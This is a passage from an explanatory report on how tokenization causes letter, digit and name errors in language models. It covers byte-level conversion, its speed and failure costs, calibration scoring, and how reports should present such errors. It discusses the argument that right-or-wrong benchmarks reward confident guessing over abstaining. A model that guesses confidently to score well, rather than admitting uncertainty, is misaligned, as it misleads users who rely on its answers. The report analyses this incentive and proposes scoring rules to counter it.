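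The model then had to relearn how to read, first from dialogues and dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, then from Wikipedia articles as well. The original model had written all the dialogue answers and dictionary texts. After the first stage, the converted model could read Chinese but couldn't translate any of 12 English technical terms into Chinese. It learned all 12 during the second stage. Training took about 1,430 hours of computing on H200 chips, not counting the time to generate the training text.

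The model kept most of its abilities. Its scores on a harder math test, a coding test and a general knowledge test changed by amounts small enough to be chance. It lost 4.5 to 4.7 points on Chinese exam questions, 4.1 to 6.2 points on instruction following with thinking turned off, and 4.0 points on GSM8K, an easier math test, with thinking turned on. The researchers ran each test only once.

#### Letters without thinking

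The most important result is that the converted model could do much of its work with characters without thinking.

| Test | Original, no thinking | Bytes, no thinking | Original, thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| EXECUTE (English) | 76.0% | 83.2% | not tested | not tested |
| EXECUTE (Chinese) | 81.6% | 93.9% | not tested | not tested |
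| The team's own Chinese test | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

The improvement was clearest in Chinese. On EXECUTE, accuracy without thinking rose from 48.5% to 91.5% for swapping two characters and from 65.5% to 99.5% for inserting one. *One Byte, One Token* concludes that these skills no longer rely on thinking.

In English, the converted model without thinking replaced letters correctly in 71.2% of cases, up from 37.2% before conversion, but swapped two letters correctly in only 22.5%. With thinking, it got every swap right. Thinking also raised its CUTE score from 84.0% to 91.2%. The original model with thinking scored higher than the converted model without it.

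The experiment also lacks a comparison like the one in *Bolmo*. Only the converted model was trained on a dictionary of characters, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the conversion.

#### The cost in speed

Both models take about the same number of steps per second, but a step now produces one byte instead of a whole token. English output fell from 115.4 to 24.3 characters per second and Chinese output from 33.1 to 7.7, both between a fifth and a quarter of the original speed. With a Chinese input of 65,536 bytes, the wait for the first output grew from 4.5 to 29.6 seconds.

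Using a byte-level model slows down every answer, whereas thinking slows down only the answers that need it. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 200 tokens and thinking about a letter question adds 2,000. If 1% of questions are about letters, thinking adds an average of 20 tokens per answer, or 10%. At 4.35 bytes per English token, the byte-level model needs 870 steps for every ordinary answer. Thinking would add as many steps on average only if about a third of all questions were about letters. This comparison assumes that the system can recognize letter questions, which is difficult.

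#### New failures

Conversion also introduced errors that the original model rarely or never made.

| Failure | Observation | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Output that never ends | In an earlier test model, 34 of 198 answers reached the length limit without a result. | Some randomness in choosing bytes, and separate limits for thinking and answering |
| Invalid characters | The model produces a sequence of bytes that is not a character. | A filter that allows only valid next bytes |
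| Wrong but valid characters | A multiplication sign became a geometric shape. | Less randomness |
| Repetition | 46% of the answers the model generated contained repeated sequences. | Further training |
| Lost knowledge about characters | Accuracy at choosing a Chinese character with the same sound fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. | More training text in Chinese, though nobody has tested how much |
| Lost languages | Without thinking, the model could still write properly in 11 of 22 languages, compared with 21 for the original. | Training text in those languages |

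Ordinary models can also produce invalid characters. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that any vocabulary containing incomplete characters can produce invalid text. A byte-level model has more chances to do so because it makes three separate choices for most Chinese characters. The filter that blocks invalid bytes needs careful testing. In one setup, it read the output one byte late, blocked the correct bytes and filled the text with invalid characters, so the team believed the model had not learned Chinese.

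Repetition is difficult to suppress while the model is running. The usual penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but almost every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalty soon applies to nearly all of them. Training can reduce repetition, but one preference-based attempt lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 97.7% to 80.7%.

Wrong but valid characters and lost knowledge are the most serious causes of confident errors, because the output looks normal. In the test of similar sounds, 71 of the 85 wrong answers were option A, the first of four. The model apparently defaulted to it, much like the small models that answered "1" to almost every letter-counting question.

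### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on how often the task involves characters and on whether a program can do the exact part.

| Situation | Start with | Check | Consider next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional letter questions | Separate letters with a running count, or a thinking mode | The letters match the original word, and a program gets the same count. | Code, if errors continue or the text is long |
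| Financial figures | Code with decimal arithmetic | The reply contains the program's exact result, including final zeros. | Commas in numbers that the model must read itself; a new number tokenizer only after tests on real figures |
| Names in records | A placeholder for each name, which a program replaces with the name from the record | Every name matches the record exactly once accents are in one form. | A test of exact copying, if the model has to write the names itself |
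| Training a new model | A subword tokenizer and a small share of spelling exercises | The model handles new words and new letter tasks, without losses in math, other languages or calibration. | Conversion to bytes, if most of the work depends on characters and the loss of speed is acceptable |

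## Scoring and reporting these errors in an evaluation

To tell whether a remedy works, an evaluator needs a score that reflects token-related errors, and an average over all questions usually does not. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them token-sensitive, and a model gives every answer with 90% confidence.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
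| Ordinary | 950 | 855 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Token-sensitive | 50 | 25 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

The 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy on token-sensitive questions shrinks to 2 points over the whole test because those questions make up only 5% of it. With that overall gap and an expected calibration error of 0.02, the model looks well calibrated. If token-sensitive questions made up 1% of the test, the overall gap would be 0.4 points.

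Slight underconfidence on the ordinary questions can completely hide overconfidence on the token-sensitive ones. If the model got 875 of the ordinary questions right instead of 855, its overall accuracy would be 90%, and it would appear perfectly calibrated despite being 40 points overconfident on the token-sensitive questions.

Evaluators should report results for token-sensitive questions separately, with one row each for letters, digits, dates and names. They should assign questions to these groups before running the model, because a group made up of questions the model got wrong will always show overconfidence. Each group also needs enough questions for a precise estimate of accuracy. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

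### Errors as failed classification

Separate results show how overconfident a model is, but not why it answers questions it can't answer reliably. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces such answers to both pretraining and post-training.

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. They consider a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as a classifier for this set by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors.

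Suppose there are 1,000 plausible errors, so the threshold is 0.001, and the model wrongly accepts 100 of them. Each of the 100 has a probability above 0.001, so the model must produce one of them more than 10% of the time. As a classifier, however, it has misjudged only 5% of the test set, because the other half consists of valid statements. The model therefore generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies statements. Including the valid statements that it wrongly rejects gives the general result:

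error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, so a base model that cannot tell valid statements from errors has to produce errors. A model could avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but its δ would be large.

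Questions about letter counts have few plausible wrong answers, so |V| / |E| is not negligible. For questions with one right answer among C options, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the last two terms, in which the factor is 2 × (1 − 1/C). With ten possible counts, the factor is 1.8, so if even the best-fitting model of a given design would misjudge 10% of the statements, any model of that design will answer at least 18% of the questions wrongly.

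#### Birthdays and letter counts

Models misclassify statements for several reasons, and Kalai and colleagues use birthdays and letter counts to illustrate two of them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

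This argument does not involve the tokenizer. It fits the evidence on rare names, where how often a fact appears in the training text matters a great deal and the effect of splitting the name is uncertain.

Letter counts follow a pattern, so Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to a poor model. Either the model's design cannot represent the pattern, or it can but training has not produced a good fit. Letter-counting errors are the second kind, since a subword model can in principle store the count for every token.

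Kalai and colleagues use the example of counting the D's in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The prompt asked for only the number, and only if the model knew it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as six and seven. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is better than V3 at this task, assuming that the two had similar training data. They mention the word's split into tokens (D-EEP-SEE-K) as one difficulty that reasoning overcomes.

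That split makes the example weak evidence that tokenization caused the error, because the word's only D is a token of its own. To answer two or three, a model would have to get the letters of the other tokens wrong, miscount or give a default answer. The word may also split differently in the question, where it follows a space.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who selects models by these scores will favor the ones that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rating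 scale that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not test whether different grading would produce fewer confident errors. The Llama series in *The Alignment Paradox* only partly fits the argument. Confident errors rose after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but they had already quadrupled when the model was trained only to imitate example answers. Right-or-wrong rewards cannot directly explain that earlier rise, although developers may have chosen the examples with benchmark scores in mind.

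### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule that goes with it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above the stated threshold, t.

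| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

At t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 points, or −0.6 per question. Declining every question would score 0. If the model instead withholds 50 doubtful answers and 45 of the remaining 50 are right, it scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30 points, or 0.3 per question. Under ordinary grading, withholding those answers would lower its score from 60% to 45%.

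Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to established tests, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated in the prompt. If the penalty is unknown, a model that often abstains can score higher or lower than one that often guesses, depending on the penalty the grader chose.

Token-sensitive questions still need separate results under threshold scoring. At t = 0.75, the model in the 1,000-question example would score −1.0 per token-sensitive question and 0.52 per question overall. Declining all 50 token-sensitive questions would raise the overall score only to 0.57.

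A model also needs some sense of its own accuracy to follow the rule. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds, in separate conversations. These invented results show a model that adjusts well on ordinary questions and hardly at all on token-sensitive ones:

| Threshold | Ordinary: answered | Ordinary: right when answered | Token-sensitive: answered | Token-sensitive: right when answered |
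|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% | 96% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 95% | 95% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 98% | 94% | 52% |

The model declines more ordinary questions as the threshold rises, so it is following the instruction, but it does not identify which token-sensitive questions it will get wrong.

Later papers have built on the proposal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest adding a calibration score beside each benchmark's main score, which they consider compatible with changing how the main score works. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a methodological gap. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, accept that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but note that training a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold things it does know. For letter questions, that would mean declining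 to answer when the model could have spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### What counts as a hallucination

Evaluations often report confident errors as "hallucinations", but researchers disagree about what the word means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had.

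An evaluation's error count depends on how it treats wrong answers that express doubt. If a model is asked how many r's are in "strawberry" and answers "I'm not sure, but maybe two", an ordinary accuracy test records an error. Kim and colleagues would record expressed uncertainty, because the answer warns the reader. They call an answer confident if it shows no explicit doubt, whatever its measured probability. When they retested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector's good average may therefore come mostly from answers that already warn the reader.

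Kim and colleagues also divide errors by whether the model can answer correctly when the question is reworded. The evaluator asks the question in about ten wordings, none of which adds a hint. If any wording produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning the model has the knowledge but does not use it reliably. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

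A test that counts a model as knowing an answer if it is right at least once in ten attempts needs changes before it can be used for letter counts. A model that guesses at random among one, two and three would pass 98% of the time, because 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98. Evaluators can avoid this by requiring clearly more right answers than guessing would produce. The original rule suits birthdays better because they are much harder to guess.

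To a person, "m a r m a l a d e" is the same word as "marmalade", but the spaced version gives a subword model letters that the usual tokens don't show. An evaluator should therefore treat it as a hint and report its results separately. Asking the model to spell the word adds no information, so that version can count as one of the ten.

Hu and colleagues describe these errors as miscalibration, along with a wide range of other failures. They distinguish four kinds:

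| Kind | What fails to match | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The model's samples and a distribution that the prompt specifies | Choosing 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | Confidently stating that "strawberry" has two r's |
| Distributional | The variety of the model's answers and the variety of valid ones | Writing a Black character in a narrow set of stereotyped expressions |
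| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability and its actual success | Spending a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

A question about the letters in a word can involve two of these kinds of error. A wrong count given with high confidence is a semantic error, and failing to use an available tool is a metacognitive error. An evaluator can measure both by recording the model's confidence and tool use for each question.

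This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that well-calibrated base models must make errors, since a calibrated model that gives "two" a probability of 55% will still be wrong in 45% of such cases. Hu and colleagues also say their framework is diagnostic and does not identify causes, so calling an error miscalibration does not show whether tokenization caused it.

### How often leading models guess

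Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The test has 3,000 open questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer each one once, without tools. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

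In December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%. When these models didn't answer a question correctly, they almost always declined to answer or gave a partial answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the best net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Those figures give three different error rates:

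| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers among right and wrong answers | 12 / 91 | 13% |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 12 / 21 | about 57% |

Because the published scores are rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Even so, the model with the best net score guessed wrong on more than half of the questions it did not get right, while the Gemini models did so on 4%. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

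None of these figures isolates the effect of tokenization, because the questions test factual recall and the models differ in training and size as well as in how they split text. Testing one model on names that are matched for frequency but split differently would be much more informative about the tokenizer.

Readers need to know how a measure is defined to interpret it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Readers can compare these rates with those from AA-Omniscience only if both tests define the rate in the same way and use similar questions.

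#### Penalties in mainstream tests

Some widely used tests have moved toward what Kalai and colleagues recommend. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is their rule with a threshold of 0.5. Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has given AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. The company also gives models the option to decline when it runs multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks.

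Under the index, however, the threshold for guessing depends on a model's accuracy. The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so each wrong answer weighs more when a model is more accurate. For a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest, one more guess would raise the combined score if its chance of being right were above 50%. For a model that gets 79% right and declines the rest, the chance would have to be above about 70%.

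### A reporting checklist

Readers can interpret a result on token-sensitive questions only if they know how the text reached the model and how the evaluator treated doubt. A report should include at least these details, along with the exact model version and the date:

| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and version | o200k_base, run on the complete prompts | The same word splits differently in different vocabularies. If the tokenizer is not public, the report should say so. |
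| Exact prompt, including spaces | The word follows a space, in lowercase, without quotation marks | A space can change a word's tokens, or the measured confidence in an answer letter. |
| Number and date format | No commas; dates as DDMMYYYY | The format determines which digits share a token. |
| Tools and reasoning | No code; reasoning on, up to 4,096 tokens | Both can remove errors, and a length limit can leave answers unfinished. |
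| Confidence signal | A percentage, requested after the answer | Token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging can disagree. |
| Abstention rule | The prompt states t = 0.75; declining scores 0 and a wrong answer −3 | The rule affects how often a model guesses. |
| Fresh items | 400 words chosen for this test and not published before it | Models may have memorized the answers to famous examples. |

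Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also ask evaluators to state which confidence signal they used. Without that detail, "the model was 90% confident" could refer to any of several measurements.

The Artificial Analysis methods page is a useful example of how to report general settings. It lists the number of questions and attempts, the tools allowed, the length limits and the temperature, which is normally 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models. Evaluators should also report the test version. When Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

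Using new questions may matter more when testing models on the letters in a word than on ordinary facts. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so publishing some questions gave models little visible advantage. But probably few of those questions have become as famous as the one about "strawberry".

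The results themselves should keep confident errors, doubtful errors and refusals apart. In this invented example, the last two rows use the same 400 words, and the score uses t = 0.75:

| Group | Right | Wrong, no doubt shown | Wrong, doubt expressed | Declined | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (950) | 836 | 57 | 19 | 38 | 0.64 |
| Letter positions, plain words (400) | 220 | 160 | 8 | 12 | −0.71 |
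| Letter positions, letters separated (400) | 340 | 48 | 4 | 8 | 0.46 |

Separating the letters removes 112 of the 160 confident errors, which suggests that tokenization is a major cause. The model declines only 12 of the plain-word questions, so it seldom detects the problem. Readers could not learn either result from the overall accuracy of 80% alone.
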